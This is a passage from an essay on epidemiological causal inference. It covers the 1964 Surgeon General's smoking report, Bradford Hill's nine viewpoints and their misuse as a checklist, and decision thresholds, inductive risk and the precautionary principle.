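Specificity added much less. The committee defined it as how well one thing, such as lung cancer, predicts another, such as smoking. It estimated that about 90 per cent of lung cancer in men was associated with cigarettes. Smoking was also associated with many other diseases, but the committee replied that few of those associations were nearly as strong. Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, called this a specificity in the magnitude of the association. Specificity in this sense is largely the same as strength, and the committee admitted that the two could not be entirely separated.

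The temporal relationship criterion required smoking to come before the disease. Smokers usually started young and fell ill late, so the committee said that the evidence met this condition "at least superficially". It could not rule out that some cells had begun to change before a person's first cigarette, but it knew of no evidence that this happened.

Coherence required the explanation to fit what was already known about the disease. The committee gave this criterion more space than any other and used it to answer several of the older objections.

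Fisher had objected that lung cancer had risen mostly in men. A 1955 survey showed that 67.5 per cent of American women had never smoked, compared with 22.9 per cent of men. Women over 65 who smoked had typically started at about 40, while those aged 25 to 34 had started at about 20. Men died of lung cancer five times as often as women, but the ratio fell to 1.4 after adjusting for smoking habits. Among non-smokers it was 1.3. Different smoking habits therefore explained most of the gap, though perhaps not all of it.

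The committee had a weaker answer to Little's point that Americans smoked more than the British but had less than half as much lung cancer. Americans left an average of 30.9 millimetres of each cigarette unsmoked, and the British left 18.7. If both smoked 70-millimetre cigarettes, Americans burned about a quarter less of each one. This would roughly cancel out the extra 30 per cent that Americans smoked, but it would not explain why their death rate was less than half the British rate. Older people were also much more likely to smoke in Britain than in the United States, and the committee left open whether air pollution contributed.

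The committee placed dose-response under coherence too, and considered it the best evidence for coherence. The risk of lung cancer rose with the amount smoked in every cohort study that had data on both. It was lower among people who had stopped smoking, and lowest among those who had stopped longest ago.

### Women and the undecided diseases

Terry released the report on Saturday, 11 January 1964, partly to limit its effect on the stock market. The committee concluded that cigarette smoking was causally related to lung cancer in men and that its effect far outweighed that of all other factors. It said only that the data for women, "though less extensive, point in the same direction".

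The committee had good reasons for reaching different verdicts on men and women. None of the seven cohort studies had results for women yet. In Doll and Hill's enlarged hospital study, 37 per cent of the women with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 55 per cent of the female controls. This gives an odds ratio of about 2, compared with about 9 for men. But the larger case-control studies of women did find that risk rose with the amount smoked, and Burney had put the risk for women who smoked more than a pack a day at five times that of non-smokers.

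The verdicts on other diseases show how much evidence the committee required. These are its pooled figures for men who smoked only cigarettes:

| Cause of death | Deaths expected at non-smokers' rates | Actual deaths | Mortality ratio | Did the committee call smoking a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 170 | 1,833 | 10.8 | Yes |
| Bronchitis and emphysema | 90 | 546 | 6.1 | Yes for chronic bronchitis, undecided for emphysema |
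| Cancer of the larynx | 14 | 75 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Cancer of the oesophagus | 34 | 113 | 3.4 | Undecided |
| Cancer of the bladder | 112 | 216 | 1.9 | Undecided |
| Coronary artery disease | 6,431 | 11,177 | 1.7 | Not proven |

The ratio clearly mattered, but the committee also weighed other evidence. It accepted smoking as a cause of cancer of the larynx, despite having only 75 deaths to go on, because ten case-control studies agreed with the cohorts, there was a clear dose-response, and pathologists had found abnormal cells in smokers' throats. For cancer of the oesophagus, it had six case-control studies, only two of which showed a dose-response, and no comparable studies of tissue.

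*Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* compares what the committee promised with what it did. Strength and coherence seem to have decided most of the verdicts on cancer. The committee did not mention specificity or temporal relationship when it considered cancers of the larynx, oesophagus and bladder. It may have applied them without saying so, but readers cannot check this. Publishing the criteria in advance was an improvement on earlier statements, but the committee worked through all five only in its discussion of lung cancer.

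The standard was also high enough to miss real effects. The 1982 Surgeon General's report accepted smoking as a cause of cancer of the oesophagus but still not of the bladder. Scientists now accept that it causes both. It was reasonable to hesitate about a ratio as low as 1.9 on the 1964 evidence, but leaving the question undecided did not mean that smoking was safe for the bladder.

Coronary disease made this problem much more serious because it accounted for 45 per cent of the smokers' extra deaths, compared with 16 per cent for lung cancer. The committee said that cigarettes had not been proven to cause coronary disease, but that it was "more prudent from the public health viewpoint" to assume they did than to wait until no uncertainty remained. It thus asked for less evidence to justify precautions than to declare a cause.

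### Brownlee's objection

The committee's verdict did not satisfy every statistician. *Skepticism, statistical methods, and the cigarette* (2004) reports that many senior biostatisticians and epidemiologists had worried about the quality of the smoking studies in the 1950s, and some of those doubts outlasted the committee's report. In 1965 K. A. Brownlee reviewed the report at length in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* and defended Fisher's gene hypothesis. He quoted the statistician Udny Yule's warning that showing that the facts agree with one hypothesis is quite different from showing that they exclude all others.

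The committee had tried to rule out a genetic explanation. It pointed out that lung cancer had increased in many countries within a few decades, much too fast for human genes to have changed. But Fisher had never claimed that genes explained the increase. The committee also cited the lower risk among people who had quit, but conceded that the ability to quit might be inherited.

The committee had a better argument against a genetic explanation, which was that different kinds of smoking went with different cancers. Pipes and cigars were linked more closely to cancers of the mouth and larynx than to lung cancer, while cigarettes were linked most strongly to lung cancer. A genetic explanation would need one inherited constitution that led people to cigarettes and lung cancer, and another that led them to tobacco of any kind and to cancers of the mouth and larynx. This is possible, but much less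 likely than smoke causing cancer where it touches the body. The most direct test would have been to compare cancer in twins with different smoking habits, but the committee noted that nobody had enough data.

In 1965 Brownlee could therefore fairly say that the gene hypothesis had not been refuted, though the committee had good reason to think it improbable. His wider point about alternatives was correct, and the committee had said much the same about the limits of statistics. But if scientists had to rule out every possible alternative before naming a cause, they could never name one, even after an experiment. The committee instead asked which explanation best fitted all the evidence.

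Hickey and Allen (1983) revived the objection in *Surgeons General's Reports on Smoking and Cancer*, citing Brownlee and arguing that judgment is opinion, not scientific evidence. They overlooked the difference between a bare opinion and a judgment with published reasons that others can test. But the Public Health Service answered them poorly. It said that dozens of experts had reviewed its latest report and that the American Medical Association and the World Health Organization agreed with it, and it did not discuss the gene hypothesis.

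The Nordic twin study later made the comparison the committee could not. It was the most direct test so far of the explanation Brownlee defended, and its results went against that explanation. He was right, though, that the 1964 evidence left a gap in the argument.

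## Hill's nine viewpoints of 1965 and their use as a checklist

On 14 January 1965, a year after the Surgeon General's committee reported, Austin Bradford Hill addressed the first meeting of the Royal Society of Medicine's new Section of Occupational Medicine. Factory doctors often noticed that a disease was more common among workers in a particular trade than among other people, without knowing what in the trade was responsible. Hill asked when they could conclude from such an association that the work caused the disease.

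Hill said he had neither the wish nor the skill to discuss the philosophy of causation. For preventing disease, the decisive question was whether changing the exposure would change how often the disease occurred. If less dust in a mill would mean fewer sick workers, the dust is a cause in this sense, even if nobody knows which part of it does the harm. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* points out that he never defined a causal effect but seems to have been thinking of a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people had their exposure been different.

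Hill started from a clear association that chance could not easily explain. He then listed nine aspects of it to consider before deciding that causation was the most likely interpretation:

| Viewpoint | What Hill looked for | His example | The limit he put on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | The disease is many times as common among exposed people | Chimney sweeps died of scrotal cancer at some 200 times the rate of workers without special exposure to tar or mineral oils | A slight association can still be causal |
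| Consistency | Different people find the association in different places, circumstances and times | 29 case-control and 7 cohort studies of smoking and lung cancer | Sometimes nobody can repeat the observation |
| Specificity | The exposure goes with particular diseases and not with other causes of death | Nickel refiners had too many cancers of the lung and nose, and of nothing else | Infected milk caused scarlet fever, diphtheria, typhoid and several other diseases |
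| Temporality | The exposure comes before the disease | A diet may lead to a disease, or the early disease may change the diet | The problem may not arise often |
| Biological gradient | More exposure goes with more disease | Lung cancer deaths rise with the number of cigarettes smoked | Exposure is often hard to measure |
| Plausibility | Existing biology can explain the effect | A 19th-century essayist thought it absurd to blame typhus on vermin, which do carry it | We cannot demand it, because it depends on the knowledge of the day |
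| Coherence | The causal explanation does not seriously conflict with known facts about the disease | Smokers' airways contain abnormal cells | Missing laboratory evidence does not cancel findings in people: arsenic causes human skin cancer, but nobody had produced it in animals |
| Experiment | The disease becomes rarer when people reduce the exposure | A factory cuts its dust, or smokers stop | Such evidence is only occasionally available |
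| Analogy | A similar exposure is known to cause similar harm | After thalidomide and rubella, slighter evidence would do against another drug or virus in pregnancy | This is fair only in some circumstances |

Hill put strength first because, if smoking did not cause so large an excess of lung cancer, the real cause would have to be very closely tied to smoking. Cornfield had made the same argument algebraically. Hill also cited John Snow's study of the London cholera epidemic of 1854. Houses that took polluted water from the Southwark and Vauxhall Company had 71 deaths per 10,000. That rate was fairly low, but it was 14 times the rate among houses with cleaner water from the Lambeth Company.

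Hill was right to warn against dismissing slight associations, but he illustrated the point badly. He noted that few people who carry the meningococcus, a bacterium, fall ill with meningococcal meningitis. Carriers' risk is low, but the association is strong. People without the bacterium never get this form of meningitis, so the relative risk is enormous. Smoking and coronary thrombosis, which he had mentioned a few lines earlier, was a better example. Smokers' death rate from it was at most double that of non-smokers, and he still thought there was good evidence that smoking was the cause.

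On consistency, Hill warned that repeating a flawed study in the same way will reproduce its error. Suppose researchers ask patients with perforated ulcers about recent domestic crises, and use hernia patients as controls. A man with a perforated ulcer must go to hospital at once, even if his wife has just left him, but a man with a hernia can put off his operation until the crisis has passed. The ulcer patients will therefore report more crises even if crises never cause ulcers, and every exact repetition of the study will find the same result. Hill therefore gave more weight to agreement between different methods, such as case-control and cohort studies.

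The Surgeon General's 2004 report on smoking describes a modern example. Many observational studies found less heart disease among women who took hormone replacement therapy after the menopause, but a large randomised trial, the Women's Health Initiative, then found more cardiovascular disease among the women it assigned to the treatment. Many observational studies can agree and still be wrong if healthier women tend to choose the treatment wherever it is studied.

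### The nickel refiners

Hill thought one case strong enough to accept without any replication. About a thousand men worked at a nickel refinery in South Wales or drew pensions from it. Between 1929 and 1938 they died as follows:

| Cause of death | Deaths | Deaths expected at national rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer of the lung | 16 | 1 |
| Cancer of the nasal sinuses | 11 | A fraction of one |
| Cancer at all other sites | 11 | 10 to 11 |
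| All other causes | 67 | 72 |

The entire excess was among men who worked in the chemical processes. Doll later counted deaths from 1948 to 1956 and found 48 from lung cancer, against 10 expected, and 13 from nasal cancer, against 0.1 expected. But he studied the same refinery, so this was not a replication in Hill's sense. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, and until shortly before Hill spoke, animal experiments had given no clue.

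Other explanations fit these figures badly. The men did not die more often of other causes, as they should have if the refinery had hired unhealthy men. Heavy smoking could not account for the lung cancers either, because most British men already smoked. If 80 per cent of men smoked and smokers had ten times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, a workforce in which every man smoked would have only about 1.2 times the national rate.

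The refinery had also changed its process in 1923, long before anyone suspected a hazard. No man who joined after that year had developed cancer of the nose, and these later recruits had no excess of lung cancer. The delay between exposure and cancer is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because by 1956 the first of these recruits had joined 33 years earlier, and the men who died in the 1930s had joined at most about 38 years before their deaths. Hill wondered whether anyone would hesitate to accept this evidence as proof of a grave industrial hazard.

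### Any other explanation, and the misuse of significance tests

Hill did not believe in hard-and-fast rules of evidence for cause and effect. He thought that none of his nine viewpoints could settle the matter and that none was indispensable. He meant them to help people answer a single question: "is there any other answer equally, or more, likely than cause and effect?" Rival explanations need only be less likely than causation, not impossible. Brownlee had demanded more than this of the Surgeon General's committee.

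Like the committee, Hill thought that no significance test could answer this question. In 1930 he had studied workers in Lancashire cotton mills who cleaned the raw cotton in dusty cardrooms. From age 30 to 60 they had more than three times as much respiratory illness as other mill workers, but no more illness of other kinds. When he looked back at his 36 tables, he found no significance tests, and he did not think one would have added anything.

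Hill agreed that significance tests had been a useful corrective when doctors drew conclusions from "two men and a laboratory dog". By 1965 he thought the emphasis on them had perhaps gone too far, and he had heard that some American editors returned articles that contained no tests. A significant result could distract from the fact that a fifth of the patients had been lost to follow-up, or that 30 per cent of the sample had never been contacted.

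He also complained that researchers often took "no significant difference" to mean no difference. If 2 of 100 exposed workers fall ill, compared with 1 of 100 others, the difference is far from significant. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the relative risk runs from about 0.2 to 22, so the study cannot distinguish a harmless exposure from a very dangerous one.

Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, consider this part of the address more valuable than the famous list and complain that hardly anyone cites it. They note that researchers now report confidence intervals but often check only whether the interval includes the value for no association, which amounts to a significance test. They also fault Hill for relying on intuition when he judged the cardroom difference too large for chance or bias to explain, without calculating how much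 bias it would take. Later research showed that even experts have poor intuitions about such quantities. The E-value for a relative risk of 3 is 5.4, so Hill's judgment was reasonable with respect to confounding, but this calculation does not cover faults in the sickness records.

### Where the list came from

Five of the nine viewpoints are the committee's five criteria in a different order. Hill cited its report and took the word "coherence" from it. Of his other four viewpoints, only analogy was clearly new. The committee's discussion of coherence had covered dose-response, biological evidence and the lower risk among people who had quit smoking, which Hill listed separately as biological gradient, plausibility and experiment.

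The committee also built on earlier work. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* traces the problem back to Robert Koch's postulates for infectious diseases, which required researchers to isolate a microbe and reproduce the disease with it in the laboratory. Researchers could not apply these rules to cigarettes. Americans looked for a replacement during the 1950s, partly because Jacob Yerushalmy had attacked Ancel Keys's correlation between diet and deaths from heart disease for neglecting bias and confounding. Many of Hill's points appear, according to the 2004 report, in papers by Lilienfeld and by Yerushalmy and Palmer in 1959, and by Sartwell in 1960, though Hill's reference list includes none of them.

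Hill set out the same considerations again in 1965 at the Royal Statistical Society, where William Cochran, the committee's statistician, read a paper on observational studies. According to *Statistical science*, when Hill proposed the vote of thanks, he stressed that the considerations were neither necessary nor sufficient conditions for causation.

### From viewpoints to criteria

The committee had called its five points "criteria". Hill never used that word for his nine viewpoints, but textbooks and journals soon did, and health agencies and courts also began using the list. *Vitamin D and Health* reports that Google Scholar listed 14,097 publications citing the address by June 2026.

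Phillips and Goodman say that teachers usually present the list as boxes to tick, without any method for deciding whether to tick a box or what to conclude from the ticks. Hill was partly to blame, because he wrote a short numbered list, which is easy to teach, and repeated it in his textbooks until he died without developing it or giving further arguments for it.

Recent papers use Hill's viewpoints as a checklist. *The Association of Periodontitis With Cardiovascular Disease Parameters*, a review on gum disease and the heart, has a table of yes and no boxes and finds that three of the nine criteria can be satisfied. In *The physical activity paradox and all-cause mortality*, two assessors rated each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. *Does Cannabis Use Contribute to Schizophrenia?* counts five of nine in favour and attributes to Hill the idea that causation becomes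 more likely as more criteria are met, though Hill proposed no such count. *Vitamin D and Health* goes furthest, arguing that satisfying the criteria can in several respects be stronger evidence than a significant result in a randomised trial.

A checklist also needs cut-offs, which Hill did not supply. The gum disease review requires a relative risk or odds ratio of at least 2 for strength. The association between smoking and coronary disease, with a ratio of 1.7, would fail that standard, although smoking does cause coronary disease. The Surgeon General's committees may have used an unstated cut-off. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* pooled the case-control studies of four cancers available in 1964 and 1982 and found that neither committee had named smoking as a cause where the combined odds ratio was below 3. The association with bladder cancer was real, but its combined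 odds ratio was below 3.

In *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence*, Kundi (2006) points to another common mistake, treating missing evidence for causation as evidence against it. An empty box for biological gradient adds the same amount to the score whether researchers measured the dose and found no trend or nobody measured it.

Savitz, Pearce and Rothman (2025) repeat the complaint in *Hill's Considerations Are Not Causal Criteria*, objecting that people still treat the list as something "to be scored and summed", when no algorithm can establish a cause. In their view a causal explanation gains support gradually, as competing explanations such as chance and bias fail to account for the association. They also think Hill's hints about bias are outdated, because researchers can now estimate the likely size of a bias directly.

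In a second paper, *Causal criteria and counterfactuals; nothing more (or less) than scientific common sense* (2006), Phillips and Goodman argued that people who want criteria read too much into Hill's list, while those who dismiss it as flawed undervalue it. In *Post–Modern Epidemiology* (2019), Davey Smith defends even specificity, which Kenneth Rothman had called useless and misleading in his influential 1986 textbook. Researchers now routinely check whether an exposure is also associated with outcomes it could not plausibly affect, which they call *negative controls*. Davey Smith points out that this is Hill's specificity under a new name. The nickel refiners' normal death rate from other causes was in effect a negative control.

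### Vitamin E and nickel by both methods

A claim about vitamin E shows how far a score can stray from Hill's question. In 1993 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two studies in which people who took vitamin E supplements had a substantially lower risk of coronary heart disease. An assessor with a checklist could have ticked at least six boxes:

- strength, because the difference was substantial
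- consistency, because two studies agreed
- temporality, because people took the supplements before they fell ill
- plausibility, because vitamin E is an antioxidant and many scientists expected antioxidants to protect the heart
- coherence, because the claim did not obviously conflict with what people knew about heart disease
- analogy, because beta-carotene, another antioxidant, seemed to protect against cancer

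The nickel refinery would have scored lower than vitamin E on the evidence available in 1938, with five viewpoints met against six. The same assessor could count strength, specificity, temporality and coherence as met, and also analogy, since soot and mineral oil were known to cause cancer in other trades. But there was only one refinery, no measured dose and no known agent, and nobody had yet compared the men who joined before 1923 with those who joined after.

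Hill's question reverses the order. An obvious rival explanation for the vitamin E results was that people who buy supplements tend to look after themselves in other ways. Suppose the pills do nothing, regular exercise halves the risk of heart disease, and 80 per cent of people who take the pills exercise, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else. The pill-takers' risk will then be 25 per cent lower. A second, independent habit with the same pattern would make it 44 per cent lower. Researchers can adjust for the habits they measure, but they are unlikely to measure all of them well.

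This rival explanation would also satisfy most of the viewpoints ticked on the checklist. If it were true, every study would still find a substantial difference, and the pills would still come first. Plausibility and analogy depended on an unproven theory about antioxidants. Six ticks therefore did little to show which explanation was right. For the nickel refiners, it is hard to think of a rival explanation that would produce cancers of the nose and lung among process workers without affecting their deaths from other causes.

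Davey Smith did not believe the vitamin E results when they appeared, but the public did. By about 2000, more than a third of American adults were taking supplements that contained the vitamin. Randomised trials then repeatedly found no benefit for the heart. Differences in treatment or timing cannot easily explain the conflict, because the trials tested the same supplements that people in the earlier studies had taken, and those studies had reported a benefit within a few years.

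Such examples are easy to pick once the answer is known. Phillips and Goodman knew of no study that had checked whether conclusions based on causal criteria hold up better than others. A weakness of Hill's question is that the answer depends on which rival explanations people can think of and how likely they find them. Fisher would have said that a gene was as likely an explanation as tobacco. But his opponents could then ask how common the gene would have to be among smokers, which is a more definite point to argue about than a score of six out of nine.

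### Must the cause come first?

Many writers make temporality an exception to Hill's rule that no viewpoint is indispensable. The 2004 Surgeon General's report calls it "the sine qua non of causality", although Hill had rejected the term "sine qua non" for all nine viewpoints. Lucas and McMichael, in *Association or causation*, call it the only necessary criterion. Leija-Martinez, Ensaldo-Carrasco and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*, insert "except temporality" into their account of Hill's sentence, which contains no exception.

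They are right that a cause cannot come after its effect. If a man's tumour began before his first cigarette, smoking did not start it. But Hill was writing about the evidence people need before they judge, and researchers can have good reason to believe that an exposure causes a disease before anyone has firmly established the order of events. The 1964 committee, for example, named smoking as a cause of lung cancer without being able to show when the first cells had changed. Lucas and McMichael add that researchers do not have to measure the exposure before the disease appears. Doll and Hill's hospital patients already had cancer when they described decades of smoking.

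Evidence that a disease sometimes began before the exposure also does not rule out that the exposure can cause it. Rafi (2018), in *The Bradford Hill Criteria Don’t Hold Up*, quotes a later edition of Rothman's textbook on this point. If some patients took up smoking only after their tumours had begun, smoking did not cause those tumours, but it may still have caused the tumours of people who smoked first. To reject the causal claim altogether, one would have to show that the exposure never comes first.

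Temporality is therefore necessary whenever an exposure causes a disease, but it is sometimes possible to reach a verdict without proving it. Temporality is also weak evidence on its own. People in the vitamin E studies took their pills before developing heart disease or staying free of it, and the pills still made no difference.

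## How much evidence is enough to act? Hill's answer and later versions of it

People who have decided that an exposure causes disease must still decide what to do about it, and sometimes they have to act before they are sure. Hill discussed this in "The Case for Action", the short final section of his 1965 address. He thought that, on scientific grounds, the judgment of the evidence should be "utterly independent of what hangs upon it". But occupational doctors usually want to prevent disease, and he thought this almost inevitably led them to apply "differential standards" before deciding that an exposure was to blame.

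Hill thought relatively slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because a mistake would do no great harm. On fair evidence, a factory might replace an oil that probably caused cancer with one that did not. But he wanted very strong evidence before anyone made people burn a fuel they disliked at home, or give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar they enjoyed. Even then, he did not think it necessary to answer every critic first. All scientific work is incomplete, but he said this does not give us "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have". He cited Robert Browning's suggestion that the world may end tonight, and noted that most people still get ready to commute the next morning.

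The historian Rosner (2015) thinks the drug example referred to thalidomide, which had recently caused severe birth defects. Governments had responded much as Hill suggested. According to the James Lind Library, agencies in North America and Europe began collecting doctors' reports of suspected side effects, and several medicines have since left the market mainly because of such reports. But Phillips and Goodman call the example ill-chosen. Hill assumed women would lose little without the drug and did not consider what they might prefer. Bendectin, a popular morning-sickness drug, was later withdrawn and then rehabilitated.

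Hill put smoking in the group requiring the strongest evidence, although he had long been convinced that it caused lung cancer. His wording, however, covers only *making* people stop. A warning or a label needs less evidence because it leaves smokers free to carry on, so a mistaken warning does much less harm than a mistaken ban. A mistaken warning may still frighten people and make them less likely to believe the next one. The Ministry of Health's advisers had opposed publicising the 1950 findings because they feared alarming the public.

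### The action threshold

Hill gave no formula, and Phillips and Goodman warn against reading modern decision theory into his remarks, but a simple formula expresses the idea. Let p be the probability that an exposure is harmful. If people act and it is harmless, they have paid C for a false alarm. If they do not act and it is harmful, they lose L, which is the damage that acting would have prevented minus what acting would have cost. The expected cost of a false alarm is (1 − p)C, and the expected cost of wrongly doing nothing is pL. Acting is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

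p > C/(C + L)

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*, the probability of harm above which acting is better than waiting.

Doctors have a similar rule for treating patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, in which the threshold is 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. If L replaces B and C replaces H, the two formulas are the same. Doctors have not used the model widely because its thresholds have seemed implausibly different from those they apply in practice.

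Suppose that a safer oil would cost a factory an extra £20,000 and, if the old oil causes cancer, would prevent harm worth £100,000. C is then £20,000 and L is £80,000, so the factory should change the oil if the probability that the old one causes cancer is above 20 per cent. For the drug, suppose that restricting it causes 1 unit of harm through untreated sickness and, if the drug harms babies, prevents 100 units of harm to them. The threshold is then 1 per cent. If the untreated sickness is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 10 per cent, so it matters that Hill dismissed the women's side of the question.

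In these examples acting imposes the same burden whether or not the exposure is harmful, so the threshold is the burden of acting divided by the damage it would prevent. Hill ranked his three cases almost entirely by the burden of a false alarm. But cigarettes kill far more people than an oil in one factory, so the threshold for acting against them should be lower. A ban on smoking would require a probability of 90 per cent only if its burden in lost pleasure, lost freedom and policing were nine-tenths of the damage it would prevent. Someone who believes adults have a right to risk their own lives might accept that figure, but someone who counts only illness and death would not.

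Here p is the probability that smoking causes lung cancer, not a smoker's own chance of getting it. L should include the number of smokers who would fall ill. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that using the same outcome to define both the probability and the loss counts it twice. Significance tests can't provide p, because they deal only with chance. Phillips and Goodman think regulators should be able to ban an easily replaced chemical when there is a 50% probability that it is a hazard, without waiting for statistical proof.

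### Half measures, waiting and who pays

The formula compares one action with doing nothing, but governments usually have several options. Suppose that smoking, if harmful, does 100 units of damage, and that a government can require a warning label or ban cigarettes:

| Measure | Cost | Damage prevented if smoking is harmful | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | 0.5 | 5 | 10% |
| Ban | 40 | 80 | 50% |

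The label imposes little burden, partly because the people who most enjoy smoking can ignore it. If the probability of harm is 30 per cent, the government should require the label but not ban cigarettes. A ban is better only above 53 per cent, because it imposes 39.5 units more burden than the label and, if cigarettes are harmful, prevents 75 units more damage.

A government can also wait for better evidence. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat at once above the higher one, and test first in between. But a test is useful only if its result could change the decision. The National Academies describe an exercise test that leaves the probability of disease at 98 per cent if the result is abnormal and 76 per cent if it is normal, so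 a doctor who would treat at 50 per cent has no reason to order it.

Suppose the probability that the factory's oil causes cancer is now 30 per cent, and a year's study would change it to either 80 or 5 per cent. If the factory changes the oil now, the expected cost of a false alarm is £14,000. If it decides after the study, the expected cost of a mistake in either direction is £4,000. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the study and the extra harm to workers during the year are expected to cost less than £10,000 in total. For a cancer with a long latency, a useful study might take decades, and the workers would be exposed all that time.

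Another reason to act early is that some harm is irreversible. The factory can return to its old oil after a false alarm, but nobody can undo a cancer. Acting can also do irreversible harm, for example if a ban bankrupts a company.

The formula also adds up costs as if one person bore them all. If the factory's owner pays for the new oil but would bear only £25,000 of the £100,000 in harm, his own threshold is 80 per cent. The workers, who pay nothing for the oil, would want it changed at any probability above zero. When a patient chooses a treatment, the same person bears most of the consequences of treating or not treating, and Djulbegovic and colleagues include the patient's own values in the formula. If one patient thinks a side effect is twice as bad as another patient does, her threshold is twice as high. A government deciding whether to ban a product, however, has to set one threshold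 for everybody.

### Should the stakes affect what scientists accept?

Hill wanted to keep the stakes out of the scientific judgment, but some philosophers had already argued that this was impossible. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, so accepting a hypothesis involves a moral judgment. For example, people want more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

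In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests on a sample suggest a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis cannot serve both the vet and the doctor. Jeffrey thought the scientist should give them both the probability and let each decide. This is close to Hill's view, and the action threshold depends on it, because p has to be independent of C and L.

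Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, which takes the same kind of moral judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he admitted that his account did not resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities. The Surgeon General's committee likewise gave a verdict that smoking causes lung cancer, rather than a probability. Hill's phrase "before we convict" blurs the difference between reaching a verdict and deciding what to do about it, because a conviction is only the verdict.

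The philosopher Isaac Levi defended the separation differently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*. He argued that scientists follow the standards of their profession, such as the 5 per cent significance level, rather than setting a new one for each hypothesis. But somebody had to choose the standard, and a stricter one protects manufacturers from false alarms while leaving the public more exposed to real hazards.

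Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that the stakes matter well before anyone accepts a hypothesis. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists have read the same slides of the rats' livers three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In the third reading, which the paper industry requested, seven pathologists could not agree and resorted to majority votes. Dioxin will look more dangerous if pathologists count every borderline slide as cancer than if they count none. Hiding the doses from them could not completely solve this, because other damage to the livers could reveal which rats had received high doses.

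Scientists also had to decide what to assume about low doses. Each group had only 50 rats, so a dose that gave cancer to an extra 1 per cent would cause half an extra case on average, which is too few to detect. In a million people, the same increase would mean 10,000 extra cases. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose set limits about 100 times as high as those set by countries that assumed some risk at any dose. Douglas thinks that scientists should consider the consequences of error when they make such choices, but that wanting a result to be true is never evidence for it.

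These can be hard to tell apart in practice. Mayo (1988), in *Toward a more objective understanding of the evidence of carcinogenic risk*, describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency treated formaldehyde after the Reagan administration took office. A recommendation on the chemical was ready for the new administrator to sign, but new staff reassessed the hazard data instead. They removed the highest risk estimates, played down the rat studies that had found harm and emphasised the human studies that had not.

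This case supports Hill's rule. If officials lower an estimate of risk because regulation is expensive, and a minister then weighs the expense against that estimate, the expense counts twice. Douglas is right that scientists cannot avoid borderline choices, but they can often publish the results under each option, such as all three readings of the slides, and let the people responsible for the decision weigh the consequences. A long study involves too many small choices for scientists to do this for all of them.

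### The precautionary principle

At a 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This is one form of the *precautionary principle*, and it closely resembles Hill's remark against ignoring existing knowledge.

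The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) extends the principle to human, animal and plant health and explains how to apply it. Officials should begin with a scientific evaluation that gives reasonable grounds for concern. They may then do anything from funding a research project to passing a law, or decide not to act. They should examine the costs and benefits of each course, including doing nothing, and review any measure as new evidence appears. Like Hill, the Commission divides the labour, distinguishing the principle, which is for decision-makers, from the caution that scientists use in assessing data. The guidance covers partial measures and new information, which the formula leaves out. The Commission does not specify how probable a harm must be to justify action, and it regards the acceptable level of risk as a political question.

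Phillips and Goodman object that precautionary principles just reverse the default, restricting things until someone proves them safe instead of allowing them until someone proves them harmful. Either way, the decision rests on ignorance instead of the best estimate of the risk. This is a fair criticism of some versions, but the Commission's guidance does not generally require such a reversal. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, European consumers must usually show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. For other products, officials may ask a producer to prove the absence of danger, but only case by case.

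Some researchers combine the principle with Hill's viewpoints. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* finds that the evidence against for-profit homes clearly meets some of his criteria, and argues that precaution should apply because the residents are so vulnerable. Their vulnerability increases L, but the threshold also depends on the cost of replacing the homes.

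### Imagined catastrophes

The main objection to this way of deciding is that a large enough imagined loss would justify action on almost no evidence. If a measure costs £1 million and might prevent a loss of £1,000 trillion, the threshold is one in a billion, and hardly anyone could show that the loss is less likely than that. Jeffrey noticed the same pattern in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance that God exists makes faith worthwhile.

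European judges have dealt with this by requiring some evidence that a risk is real. In 2002 the Court of First Instance rejected a challenge by the drug company Pfizer to a ban on one of its antibiotics in animal feed, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2002). *Precautionary principle*, a commentary on case law, reports that the court did not demand conclusive evidence of the risk but held that a preventive measure could not rest on "mere conjecture".

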